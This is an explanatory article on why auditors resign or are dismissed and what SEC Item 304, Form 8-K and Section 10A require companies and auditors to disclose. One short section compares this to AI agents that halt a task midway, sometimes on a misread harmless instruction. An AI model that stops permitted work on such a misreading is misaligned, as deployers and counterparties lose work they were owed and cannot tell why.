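# Auditor Resignations and Mandatory Disclosure of Auditor Disagreements as Signals, and What They Suggest for AI Agents That Withdraw

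## What does an auditor do, and how can an audit engagement end?

An auditor is an independent accountant who examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Every US public company must have one, and when the engagement ends, the company has four business days to announce it on a public form. Many departures mean very little, such as when audit firms merge or a rival offers a lower fee. But because the auditor has seen books that outsiders have not, investors and accounting researchers have long treated some departures, especially resignations, as a possible sign of trouble. Researchers can use decades of filings and share prices to check how reliably a resignation signals trouble. The same record bears on the newer question of what people should conclude when an AI agent stops work on a task it could have finished.

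### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Management prepares a company's accounts under a set of standards called Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), and the auditor tests them. *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how. The auditor first learns how the company's internal controls operate, meaning the routines meant to keep its records accurate. It then inspects books and records, watches procedures, questions people and seeks confirmations, such as a bank's confirmation of the company's stated balance. It needs enough evidence to say whether the statements conform to GAAP "in all material respects", where a material error is one large enough to matter to an investor. If the auditor cannot say that they do, it must either make the company change the statements or decline to issue a standard report.

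The power to hire the auditor belongs to the audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of management. Companies began to form these committees as part of the reforms that followed the McKesson & Robbins scandal, in which a 1939 SEC investigation found that the company's auditor had failed to discover a fraud (PCAOB, *Furthering Our Special Relationship*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 turned the practice into law. The committee must now appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work, according to *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* directs the stock exchanges not to list companies that fail the requirements.

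Management is still involved in the relationship. The chief executive and chief financial officer often sign or acknowledge the engagement letter, which is the contract for the audit. Shareholders usually vote on the auditor's appointment too, although US law doesn't require it. *A closer look at shareholder votes against auditor ratification* (Weng, 2025) found that auditors received 97.7% of the votes on average between 2018 and 2024.

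A company pays the firm that audits it. An auditor that insists on an unwelcome correction may risk losing next year's fee, so readers of the accounts have reason to question the audit.

Under the SEC's independence rule, as Debevoise summarises it, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The SEC looks in particular at whether the auditor shares an interest with the client or has one that conflicts with the client's, checks its own work, acts as management, or advocates for the client. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the audits of public companies. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* on professional ethics lists candour, freedom from conflicts of interest and a questioning mind among the things the board expects of auditors.

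Auditors also have self-interested reasons to be independent. The Center for Audit Quality's *Balancing expertise and independence* argues that lawsuits, regulators and the value of a good reputation already push auditors towards independence, and that ending the company-pays model could reduce expertise and make audits worse. The Center is the auditors' trade body, so it is defending how its members earn their living. Its argument is still somewhat convincing for a firm with hundreds of clients, since one notorious failure could cost the firm far more than one client's fee, but less so for a small local firm that depends on a handful of clients.

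Even so, audits are not always reliable. IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, reports that inspectors found faults in 35% of the audits they examined at the large international networks in 2025. The figure had fallen from 47% in 2014 to 26% by 2022 before rising again. A fault means that the check on the accounts was weaker than it should have been, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. An audit reduces investors' risk. The US Supreme Court, in a passage that the SEC's guide quotes, said the audit requirement exists "to obviate the fear of loss from reliance on inaccurate information". Lenders and trading partners also rely on the auditor's opinion.

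### What an audit opinion says

A company wants a clean, or unqualified, opinion, in which the auditor says that the financial statements present the company's position fairly. In a qualified opinion, the auditor says that the statements are fair except for some stated matter. An adverse opinion is much worse: the auditor says that the statements as a whole are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion, usually because it could not get the evidence it needed.

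In a going-concern warning, the auditor says there is substantial doubt whether the company can stay in business over roughly the next year. The warning can accompany a clean opinion, because accounts can fairly describe a company that is about to run out of money.

A company uses these terms whenever its auditor leaves, because it must then describe the auditor's recent opinions. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) reproduces two typical filings. When American Electric Power replaced Deloitte in 2016, it reported that Deloitte's last two annual reports contained no adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification. Abakan, a much less secure company, made nearly the same statement about its auditor Skoda Minotti in 2015, except that Skoda Minotti had questioned in its reports whether Abakan could continue as a going concern.

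An opinion also covers only the final financial statements. If the auditor objects to a figure in February and management agrees to change it in March, the auditor can sign a clean opinion and outsiders will probably never hear of the disagreement. Besides the opinion, an auditor's departure is one of the few events in the relationship that the public sees.

### Resignation, dismissal and declining to stand

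An audit engagement can end in three ways. The auditor can resign, the client can dismiss the auditor, or the auditor can decline to stand for re-election, which means that it completes the current year's audit and tells the company it will not take on the next. Declining is gentler than resigning because the company gets its audit and has time to look for another firm.

The two filings above show the contrast between a company replacing its auditor and an auditor resigning. American Electric Power's audit committee invited several firms to bid, including Deloitte, its existing auditor. On the same day in July 2016, the committee chose PricewaterhouseCoopers and decided not to renew Deloitte, which stayed to finish the 2016 audit. In its filing, the company first says that the committee "determined not to renew" the engagement, and a few sentences later that this "effectively dismisses" Deloitte.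 Skoda Minotti resigned from Abakan on June 22, 2015, and Abakan had no auditor until it engaged a successor on July 23.

Companies change auditors fairly often. The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) put the average at 11% of companies a year from 2005 to 2024, with every year between 8% and 13%. A minority of these changes are resignations. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* covers 3,186 US auditor changes between 2000 and 2016, of which companies reported 724, or 23%, as resignations. That share is only a rough guide because the sample probably leaves out many changes. Its 3,186 changes in 81,691 company-years give a rate of just under 4%, far below the PCAOB's. The paper found the clearest warning signs where a company reported a resignation and had no successor ready.

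More recent counts come from Ideagen, which sells data on audits. Ideagen's *Auditor Changes Roundup* for the first quarter of 2026 lists 182 departures, of which 25 were resignations. For the second quarter, Ideagen counted 35 resignations among 175 departures. Adding the two quarters together and splitting them by type of audit firm gives a much more useful picture than the total does. (The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.)

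| Departing auditor, January to June 2026 | Departures | Dismissals | Resignations | Resignations as share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four and six other large firms | 124 | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Regional and local firms | 233 | 176 | 57 | 24% |
| All | 357 | 297 | 60 | 17% |

Large audit firms rarely resign. Three did so in six months, compared with 57 resignations by smaller firms, whose clients also tend to be small. EY's 2024 resignation from Super Micro Computer, a server maker with a market value of $49 billion, was therefore very unusual.

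How often auditors decline to stand for re-election is harder to establish. Ideagen's *Understanding the Auditor Changes database* lists all three kinds of exit, but the database's search filter offers only "dismissed" or "resigned", and the counts above use the same two categories. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed companies that had changed auditors, and about 22% said their auditor had resigned or declined to stand. That figure also combines the two kinds of exit. The sample was small, and the true figure could lie between 15% and 30%.

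In the survey, companies told GAO that they had initiated 55% of the auditor changes and the auditor had initiated 17%. They described another 20% as mutual decisions. Among large companies, 89% said the company had initiated the change. Among small companies, only 35% said so, and nearly a third called the decision mutual. Public filings have no category for a mutual decision, so the company, which writes the filing, has to choose another label.

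The label can therefore mislead in either direction. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* gives an example of each. A client that expects its auditor to resign may dismiss it first, and the public then reads of a dismissal. Another auditor may resign on good terms, with enough notice for the client to line up a replacement, and the public reads of a resignation. The dismissal could easily be the worse news. In 2024, EY was looking to "tailor its clientele", according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* for that year. EY lost 65 clients, and 50 of those departures count as dismissals, although EY probably welcomed some of them.

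Mergers between audit firms also make auditor changes harder to interpret. When one firm buys another, the acquired firm's clients move to the buyer and each reports a change of auditor, although nothing has happened at the client. Ideagen traced 152 of the 168 clients that CBIZ gained in 2025 to Marcum, whose audit business CBIZ had bought.

If some resignations are reported as dismissals, studies that compare the two will tend to underestimate the difference between them.

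### Restatements and abnormal returns

Researchers commonly use two measures to judge whether an auditor's departure meant anything. One is the restatement, a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. In a serious restatement, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement, the company must announce on a Form 8-K that investors should no longer rely on the old figures. The PCAOB's staff put these at around 3% a year between 2005 and 2024. A restatement shows that the earlier accounts, which an auditor had usually approved, were wrong, but it does not prove dishonesty. Many restatements correct innocent mistakes or misreadings of the rules, while some point to fraud or incompetence, according to the Mendoza College of Business' *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*.

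The other measure is the abnormal return, which is a share's return over a period minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −5% − (−2%) = −3%. The subtraction is needed because share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to auditors. A restatement may take a year or more to appear, whereas the abnormal return shows investors' immediate reaction to the news, whether or not that reaction was right.

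### The same question about AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. It reads documents, runs programs, sends messages and chooses what to do next. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its tasks. Its overseers are those entitled to supervise its conduct, such as the deployer's compliance staff, the model's developer or a regulator. Its counterparties are the people, firms and other agents that deal with it from outside. An agent withdraws when it stops partway through a task that it could technically continue, such as preparing a supplier's invoices for payment. It may have found forged invoices, or it may have misread a harmless instruction. The supplier waiting for its money cannot tell which, and the deployer may not be able to either. They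 are in much the same position as a shareholder who learns that the auditor has resigned, because they must decide what to conclude when someone with a closer view has stopped. This comparison is an inference, not a finding of audit research, and its weakest point is the fee. An auditor that resigns gives up a fee, which is one reason to think that it had a serious motive, but an AI agent has no fee to give up.

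## What must a US company disclose when its auditor leaves?

Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K lists what a US company must disclose when its auditor leaves. The company reports this information under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait until the next quarterly report. It must say how the engagement ended, whether it and the auditor disagreed about the accounts in roughly the last two years, and whether the auditor gave it any of several serious warnings. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's disclosure.

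Item 304 does not require a company to explain why its auditor left. The company can report both a disagreement and a dismissal without saying whether one led to the other.

### The trigger and the deadline

The company must file a *Form 8-K* with the SEC within four business days after its auditor resigns, is dismissed, or says that it will not stand for re-election. Under the form's instructions, if the event falls on a weekend or holiday, the next business day counts as day one. The deadline is therefore the following Thursday whether the auditor resigns on a Friday or a Saturday.

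The deadline applies even if the company is about to publish its annual report, according to the law firm Cooley's checklist *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. SEC staff insist that the company report the change on a Form 8-K instead of waiting to disclose it in the annual report.

It is harder to say when an auditor has resigned, because an unhappy auditor may talk about leaving for weeks. Under guidance quoted by the law firm Sidley, discussing a departure is different from giving notice of a decision, and telling the two apart is "a facts and circumstances determination". A company can therefore spend some time trying to persuade its auditor to stay, and the public hears about it only if the company fails.

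Losing one auditor and hiring the next are separate events, each with its own reporting deadline. When Skoda Minotti resigned from Abakan on Monday, June 22, 2015, Abakan had until Friday, June 26 to report it. It engaged a successor on July 23 and had until July 29 to report that. A company that makes both decisions on the same day can report them in one filing. When a company reports the departure first, investors can see that it has no auditor, the situation that research on these filings has found most worrying.

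Some events that trigger a filing reveal almost nothing about the client. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) gives the example of a reverse acquisition, in which a private company typically becomes public by merging into a listed one. Unless the same firm audited both, one auditor has to leave, and the company must report the change. Sometimes the problem is at the audit firm, as when the SEC sanctioned BF Borgers in May 2024. SEC staff (2024) reminded the firm's many clients that they had four business days to report its resignation or dismissal. If an auditor leaves because the PCAOB has revoked its registration, SEC staff require the company to say so, since readers would otherwise misunderstand the word "dismissed".

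The same rules cover the auditor of a significant subsidiary if the main auditor relied on its work.

### How the engagement ended, and what the auditor had said before

The company must state whether the auditor "resigned", "declined to stand for re-election" or "was dismissed", and give the date. The SEC's staff want the company to say specifically which of these happened. That probably explains why American Electric Power, after saying it would not renew Deloitte's engagement, added that this "effectively dismisses" the firm.

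The company must also say whether its audit committee, or the full board if it has no such committee, recommended or approved the decision to change auditors. Since the law gives the committee the power to hire the auditor, a dismissal it had not approved would be alarming. This disclosure is less useful after a resignation, because the auditor made the decision.

The company must also describe any adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification in the auditor's reports for the past two years, and any modification about an uncertainty. There is seldom much to describe, because the SEC refuses almost all such opinions. Under the SEC's manual, accounts that carry an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" qualification do not meet the filing requirements, and the annual report that contains them counts as late. A company therefore has a strong incentive to settle matters with its auditor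 before it files. Going-concern warnings are the main exception. The SEC accepts them, and its staff treat them as modifications that a company must disclose when the auditor leaves. Abakan therefore gave readers useful information when it reported that Skoda Minotti had doubted its survival. American Electric Power's statement that Deloitte had given no adverse opinion was less informative, because nearly every listed company could say the same.

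For disagreements and warnings, the company has to look back over its two most recent fiscal years and the "subsequent interim period". SEC staff read that phrase as running to the day the auditor leaves, not just to the end of the last quarter. If a company's fiscal year is the calendar year and its auditor resigns on May 10, 2026, the period runs from January 1, 2024 to May 10, 2026. A disagreement in April 2026 falls within that period, but one that ended in November 2023 does not.

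### What counts as a disagreement

Under Item 304, a disagreement must concern accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. A fee dispute doesn't count, even if it is why the auditor left. The disagreement must also be one the auditor would have referred to in its report if it hadn't been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. And it must have reached the people responsible for the financial statements at the company and those responsible for the opinion at the audit firm. A junior auditor's argument with a bookkeeper doesn't qualify unless their superiors take it up.

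Under the instructions to Item 304, a difference of opinion is enough to count as a disagreement, even if the partner in charge of the audit expressed it only orally. Small companies get no lighter treatment. The SEC has since repealed the separate small-business version of Item 304 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), which contained the same instruction about oral statements.

A company must report a disagreement with its auditor even if they resolved it. An objection that led to a corrected figure and a clean opinion therefore still becomes public if the auditor leaves within the next year.

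The one important exception is an initial difference of opinion that rested on incomplete facts or preliminary information and was settled by further facts. Suppose an auditor thinks a company has recorded a $5 million sale too early. If the company finds a delivery note showing that the goods left in December, and the auditor is satisfied, there was no disagreement. If the company has no such note and gives way by moving the sale to the next year, the dispute counts as a disagreement. The exception makes sense because auditors ask sceptical questions all the time, and listing every one would make the serious ones hard to find. But applying it takes a good deal of judgement. Most disputes involve some new information, and the company writes the first account of what settled them.

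If there was a disagreement, the company must describe it and state whether the audit committee or the board discussed it with the auditor. The company must also say whether it has authorised the former auditor to fully answer the successor's questions about the disagreement. If it has limited what the former auditor may say, it must publicly describe those limits and give its reason.

The company still doesn't have to say whether the disagreement caused the auditor's departure, so readers have to judge that themselves. By contrast, when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, the SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004) requires the company to describe the circumstances that management believes wholly or partly caused the resignation.

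### Warnings that count without any disagreement

A company might accept an auditor's warning without argument. There would then be no disagreement to report, although investors would badly want to know about the warning. Item 304 closes this gap with a list of "reportable events", which a company must disclose whether or not it disputed them:

- The auditor told the company that it lacks the internal controls needed to produce reliable financial statements.
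- The auditor told the company that it can no longer rely on what management tells it, or that it is unwilling to be associated with the statements management has prepared.
- The auditor said that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or that it had found information which, if investigated further, might undermine past or forthcoming accounts or its trust in management. It then did not do the extra work, because it left or for some other reason.
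- The auditor told the company that it had found information which, in its judgement, does materially affect the reliability of past or forthcoming accounts, and the matter was still unresolved when it left.

The last two cover a suspicion the auditor never resolved and a conclusion it had reached. If only conclusions counted, a company could avoid disclosure by dismissing the auditor before the auditor was sure.

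These events vary widely in seriousness. An auditor telling a company that it no longer believes the managers is about as serious as anything an auditor can say. A failure of controls can be much more ordinary, such as having too few qualified accounting staff. Auditors of larger companies give a separate opinion on internal controls, and the SEC requires that opinion to be adverse if there is even one "material weakness", which means a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error. SEC staff count such an adverse opinion as a reportable event. Readers therefore need to know which reportable event a company has disclosed before drawing any conclusion.

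The company must state whether it had disagreements with the auditor, even if it had none. It must also describe any reportable events, but Cooley points out that it need not state that there were none. If a filing mentions no reportable events, the company is in effect representing that none occurred.

### The Exhibit 16 letter

The company writes this disclosure itself and may want the departure to look routine, so Item 304 also gives the former auditor a chance to respond. The company must give the auditor a copy of the disclosure no later than the day it files, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company then files the letter publicly as Exhibit 16.

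Four days is often too short to obtain the auditor's letter. If the letter is not ready, the company must ask for it promptly enough to file it within ten business days after the Form 8-K. Once the letter arrives, the company must publish it within two business days, even if the ten days are not over. If Abakan filed its notice on the last permitted day, June 26, 2015, the ten business days ran to July 13, allowing for the Independence Day holiday. If the letter had arrived on June 30, Abakan would have had to publish it by July 2. The two-day limit prevents a company from delaying publication of an unwelcome letter. An auditor with many concerns can also send an interim letter that sets out the main ones, which the company must also publish within two business days of receiving it.

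Item 304 requires the company to ask the auditor for the letter, but it sets no penalty for an auditor that refuses. If the auditor does refuse, the company must disclose this in the Form 8-K or an amendment, according to the SEC's manual and a 2008 SEC staff answer. Readers then know that the auditor has not confirmed the company's account, but they cannot tell whether the auditor disagrees with it or is being cautious about lawsuits.

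If the company later amends its disclosure for any reason, it must file an updated Exhibit 16 letter from the auditor addressing the new wording, so it cannot get the auditor's agreement to one account and then substitute another. According to the rule as FindLaw reproduces it, an auditor's separate report to the SEC about a likely illegal act, under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, does not replace this letter.

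How much the letter protects investors depends on whether the auditor is willing to contradict a former client in public. The possibility of a correction within two weeks should still deter a company from leaving something out.

### Did the company consult the new auditor first?

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will accept the accounting treatment the client wants. For example, a company might want to record the whole value of a long contract this year. If its auditor refuses, the company might describe the contract to other firms and hire one that accepts the treatment. An investor who saw only the new auditor's clean opinion would not know that another firm had refused.

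Item 304 does not forbid this, but it requires the company to disclose it. The company must name its new auditor, give the date of the engagement, and say whether it consulted that firm beforehand on certain subjects. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that the period again covers two fiscal years and an interim period, this time ending on the date of the engagement.

The company must disclose that it consulted the new auditor about how to account for a specified transaction, or about the type of audit opinion it might receive, if the new auditor gave a written report or gave oral advice that the auditor concluded was an important factor in the company's decision. If the old auditor had disagreed with the company or given a reportable warning on the same subject, the company must disclose the consultation even if the advice was casual.

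The company must then identify the issues, describe the new auditor's views on them, and file those views as an exhibit if they were written. It must also say whether it consulted the former auditor on the same issues and, if so, summarise the former auditor's views, which would give investors both firms' opinions on the same transaction. The new auditor gets to review the disclosure before the company files it and may write its own letter to the SEC.

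Most filings cover consultations with the new auditor in one sentence. PLI, a body that trains lawyers, reproduces a routine example from September 2008, in which a company engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers and stated that it had not consulted the firm on any of the matters listed in Item 304. The two could still have discussed accounting. Firms that bid for an audit talk to the company at length, and a general conversation about how a firm usually treats long contracts would probably fall outside a rule about specified transactions. A company shopping for a favorable opinion could learn quite a lot from such conversations.

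A less well-known provision, Item 304(b), covers what happens after the switch. It applies if there was a disagreement or reportable event and the company, in the year of the change or the next, accounts for a similar, material transaction in a way the former auditor would apparently have rejected. The company must then disclose what its accounts would have shown under the former auditor's method. Suppose the old auditor required the company to spread revenue from three-year contracts evenly, and the new one lets it record all the revenue at once. If the company signs another such contract for $30 million, it can report $30 million of revenue this year, but it must also disclose that the old method would have given $10 million.

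### Why the SEC added each part

Companies once had to report a change of auditor only when they hired the new one. In December 1974, the SEC issued Accounting Series Release 165, which required them to report when they lost the old one. A company that couldn't find a replacement could no longer wait until it did to tell investors that its auditor had left.

The release, which the SEC (1976) later reprinted in a collection, also covered the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote. If an auditor thought the company had described a disagreement wrongly, it could add its own view, ordinarily in no more than 200 words, within ten business days of receiving the company's version. The company also had to name its audit committee members and say whether representatives of its auditors would attend the shareholders' meeting.

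Two months earlier, a memo to one of the SEC's commissioners, *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships* (Seamons, 1974), explained that the proposals of "Sandy", evidently the chief accountant John C. Burton, were meant to give auditors more leverage over management. Burton believed that companies in such disputes most often changed auditors because they wanted the new firm's laxer accounting. He therefore proposed making them show the old auditor's preferred treatment in a footnote, which would remove the benefit of switching. Item 304(b) is the modern form of that idea. The SEC division that reviews companies' filings thought such rules would involve the agency in the relationship between auditor and client, and it doubted that a disclosure agency should do that.

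That was a fair description of the rules' purpose, and Burton admitted that most of them concerned substance. He also wanted companies to disclose how they chose their auditors. He conceded that many did so on the golf course or over dinner, but hoped that having to describe a process would push them to create one. Seamons recommended publishing the proposals for comment and then examining them closely. According to the memo, Burton had himself tried to discuss matters with clients' former auditors, and they had refused. Companies must now say whether the former auditor may speak freely to its successor, which partly addresses this problem.

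By the 1980s the SEC was worried about opinion shopping. In 1984, 523 public companies changed auditors, 75% more than in 1981. Most were probably responding to competition among audit firms, but an SEC speaker told accountants in May 1985 that the agency saw opinion shopping as "on the rise". In 1988 the SEC added the questions about consulting the new auditor and the list of reportable events.

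The SEC was also finding that some of the paperwork did not arrive. In March 1988 its chief accountant, Edmund Coulson, asked the accountants' professional body to consider requiring auditors to notify the SEC when a former client had missed the deadline for filing the Form 8-K or the auditor's letter. Coulson (1988) described the request to the SEC's chairman in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*. Chenok (1988) replied that the professional body would consider requiring every departing auditor to notify the SEC, whether or not the client was late.

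The SEC cut the deadline from 15 calendar days to five business days in 1989, and to four in 2004. The second cut was part of a general overhaul of Form 8-K after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to disclose important changes "on a rapid and current basis". The SEC had first proposed two business days, with an automatic extension of two more for companies that asked. It received roughly 85 comment letters, in which some commenters supported two days and others asked for as many as ten, and it settled on four with no extension. This was a large change for many kinds of corporate news, but it shortened the deadline for auditor departures by only one day, and the SEC described the new Item 4.01 as substantively the same as the old one.

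A company must repeat the disclosure in the proxy statements shareholders see when they vote, for as long as the change remains within the look-back period. Cooley says this usually means two proxy statements. The auditor may also add about 200 words in these statements. A company that has already reported the change on Form 8-K need not repeat it in its annual report, though the company in PLI's 2008 example mistakenly did.

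### A routine filing, with and without a disagreement

American Electric Power's filing of July 2016, when it replaced Deloitte with PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), helps show how much these rules would reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that Deloitte had thought a power station was worth far less than the company said, and that the company had accepted Deloitte's view before Deloitte signed its latest audit report. The table compares the real filing, or what Item 304 required of it, with the one the company would have had to make in that case.

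| Subject | Routine change, as in 2016 | With the imagined disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How it ended | The company "effectively dismisses" Deloitte | The same words; no need to link the dismissal to the dispute |
| Who decided | The audit committee, after taking bids | The same, plus whether the committee or board discussed the dispute with Deloitte |
| Past opinions | No adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification in two years | The same, because Deloitte got its way before signing |
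| Disagreements | A statement that there were none | A description of the dispute over the power station, although the two sides had resolved it |
| Access for the successor | Nothing required | Whether Deloitte may answer PwC's questions fully, and any limits |
| Consulting PwC beforehand | A statement that the company did not, or no mention | If it asked PwC about the power station, PwC's view and any view Deloitte gave when consulted |
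| Exhibit 16 letter | Deloitte states whether it agrees | Deloitte accepts the description of the dispute or corrects it |
| Later accounts | Nothing further | If a similar valuation comes up and PwC accepts a higher figure, the effect of using Deloitte's approach |

The lines about the dismissal and the past opinions would be the same in both versions, so an investor who skimmed the filing for the word "resigned" or for a bad audit opinion would miss the dispute.

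The company had to file in July, when it made the decision, but Deloitte stayed on to finish the 2016 audit, most of which remained. The look-back period runs until the auditor leaves, so companies in this position normally amend the filing once the last audit is finished. A disagreement that arose over the winter would have had to go into the amendment, with a new letter from Deloitte.

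## What must the auditor itself report, and to whom?

Item 304 mostly binds the company, but the auditor has its own reporting duties, nearly all of them private. The auditor reports to the client's audit committee during every audit. If it finds a likely illegal act that the company will not correct, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act can require it to report to the SEC. When it leaves, it should answer the next auditor's questions, provided the client agrees. Investors do not see these reports, though they may learn the same facts later from the company's filings.

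Since 2002, Section 10A has required the auditor to tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one it prefers. The auditor must also give the committee important written exchanges with management, such as a list of differences the company left uncorrected. So the committee privately receives something like the footnote Burton wanted companies to publish. The law also makes the committee responsible for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management.

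### How a suspicion becomes a report to the SEC

Congress added Section 10A to the Act in December 1995. It requires every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts. The text in the U.S. Code defines an illegal act very broadly, as a breach of any law or of any rule with the force of law. The auditor's duties then run as follows:

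1. The auditor comes across information suggesting that an illegal act may have occurred. It must decide whether one is likely and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. It must do this even if the act looks too small to matter to the accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor tells the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the audit committee is adequately informed. It can skip this only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
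3. The auditor considers how the company has responded. It must report directly to the board of directors if it concludes that the act materially affects the accounts, that senior management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company has one business day after the board receives the report to notify the SEC. It must give the auditor a copy of that notice.
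5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day.
6. If the auditor resigns, it must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

An auditor who resigns must therefore still report. The summary in the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) mentions only a choice between resigning and reporting, so a reader relying on it alone might think that an auditor could avoid reporting by resigning.

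Suppose an auditor finds that a sales manager paid a $50,000 bribe to win a $40 million contract. The bribe is small, but the possible fines and the loss of the contract could easily be material. The auditor tells management and the audit committee, and they do nothing. On Monday, the auditor reports to the board. The company has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by the end of that day, it must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday, whether or not it also resigns.

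The one-day limits apply only at the end of this process. Before that, the law requires action "as soon as practicable" and "timely" remedies, so a company that keeps promising to investigate could probably delay a report for some time.

It is also less clear what happens if an auditor leaves early, while it has only a suspicion. The provision on reports after resignation refers to an auditor that leaves because it did not receive the company's notice. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review of how Section 10A worked, states more broadly that the section's requirements still apply if the auditor resigns. Item 304 covers part of this gap, because a suspicion that the auditor raised with the company but never resolved can be a reportable event.

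### The legal risks of reporting and of staying silent

An auditor that accuses its client of breaking the law might expect the client to sue. Under Section 10A, no audit firm is liable in a private lawsuit for any finding, conclusion or statement in a report that it sends to the SEC under these provisions. Rule 10A-1, which sets out how to deliver the reports, extends the same protection to an auditor's report that the company itself forwards, as the text on FindLaw shows. (Rule 10A-2 concerns auditor independence, which Section 10A also covers, for instance by barring auditors from keeping their clients' books.)

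The protection does not stop the SEC from acting against the auditor, and it does not cover the public Exhibit 16 letter. An auditor therefore has more legal protection when it reports a problem to the regulator than when it tells investors.

If an audit firm wilfully fails to send a required report, the SEC can impose a civil penalty on the firm and on anyone else who caused the failure. The SEC argues that the reporting duty gives auditors more leverage to make management correct illegal acts. That seems right, since an auditor can tell management that the law requires the report, and management then has less reason to try to dissuade the auditor from sending it.

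### What the SEC may know before investors do

The company's notice and the auditor's report both go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. The notice must identify the company and the auditor, give the date the company received the auditor's report, and summarise or attach that report. The company may add its own view of the matter. According to GAO, the chief accountant's staff then forward what they receive to the SEC's enforcement division.

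Rule 10A-1 treats these documents as investigative records, so the SEC can withhold them from the public as it does its other investigative files. The SEC explains that, unlike most of its forms, which are meant to inform the markets, these reports are mainly meant to give its investigators an early warning.

In the bribery example, if the auditor resigns on March 3, the SEC must have its report that day, but the company has until March 9 to file its Form 8-K. The auditor's public letter might not appear until March 23. Investors could trade the shares for several days without knowing that the auditor had reported a likely crime, or even that it had left.

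The company and the auditor must still make all public disclosures the law requires. The SEC thinks neither is likely to publish an account inconsistent with what it has already told the SEC privately. An auditor that leaves over an uncorrected illegal act will usually have given the company a warning that counts as a reportable event, so investors should learn something within days. But if the auditor stays and the company fixes the problem after talking to the SEC, the company has no change of auditor to announce, and investors may never hear of the report.

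### How often auditors report, and what happens when they do not

Auditors and companies rarely file reports under Section 10A. According to GAO, the SEC received six up to mid-December 1999 and another 23 by May 15, 2003. The rate has stayed low since then. The SEC put the average at about five a year over the 29 years to 2025, which implies roughly 145 in all.

Companies filed about 2,800 Forms 8-K on changes of auditor in fiscal 2002. Around half followed the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which leaves some 1,400 ordinary changes. The SEC was receiving about seven Section 10A reports a year at the time, or one for every 200 ordinary changes.

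SEC officials told GAO that they investigate every report. Of the 29 companies in the reports up to May 2003, the SEC had gone on to bring actions against eight, more than a quarter, and was still investigating ten. Its allegations against the eight included recording revenue improperly and putting fraudulently valued assets on the balance sheet. It had closed the remaining 11 cases without formal action. Its reasons for closing a case included the company having gone out of business or having already corrected the problem, so the closures do not mean that the auditors were wrong.

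The numbers may be low for several reasons. The accountants' professional body told GAO that companies usually act once their auditor raises an illegal act, so the auditor has nothing left to report. The SEC points to the high threshold, since all three conditions for a report to the board must hold. Auditors may also fail to report when they should, or leave before they reach a firm conclusion.

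Enforcement cases show that some auditors failed to report. The SEC brought its first actions against auditors under Section 10A on October 31, 2000, and had filed seven by May 2003, or about one for every four reports it had received. GAO did not name the auditors. Six of the cases had settled. In five of them the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practice before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid penalties. The seventh, filed in January 2003, was still in court. In some of the cases the SEC also accused the auditor of fraud for falsely telling the public that the accounts followed accounting principles. The seven cases include only failures that the SEC discovered, so the true number of failures was probably higher.

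The PCAOB later proposed a new standard on clients' noncompliance with laws and regulations but has deferred it indefinitely, as a board member noted in the PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Effective Date Extension*.

### Telling the SEC that the engagement has ended

A more routine duty applies to auditors that leave for any reason. Within five business days, the auditor must write to the client to confirm that the relationship has ended, and send a copy to the SEC's chief accountant at the same time. The accountants' professional body wrote this rule for its member firms, and the PCAOB later took it over. The letter need not give a reason, but GAO reported that SEC staff still found the letters useful for checking whether an auditor should perhaps have sent a Section 10A report and had not.

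This rule will change on December 15, 2026, when the PCAOB's *AS 1310* takes effect. The auditor will then have to notify the company and the SEC only if the company has not reported the change of auditor on a timely Form 8-K. It must do so by the end of the fifth business day after it determines that the relationship has ended, normally one day after the company's own deadline. In the bribery example, the auditor would check on March 10 whether the company had filed by March 9, and write to the SEC if it had not.

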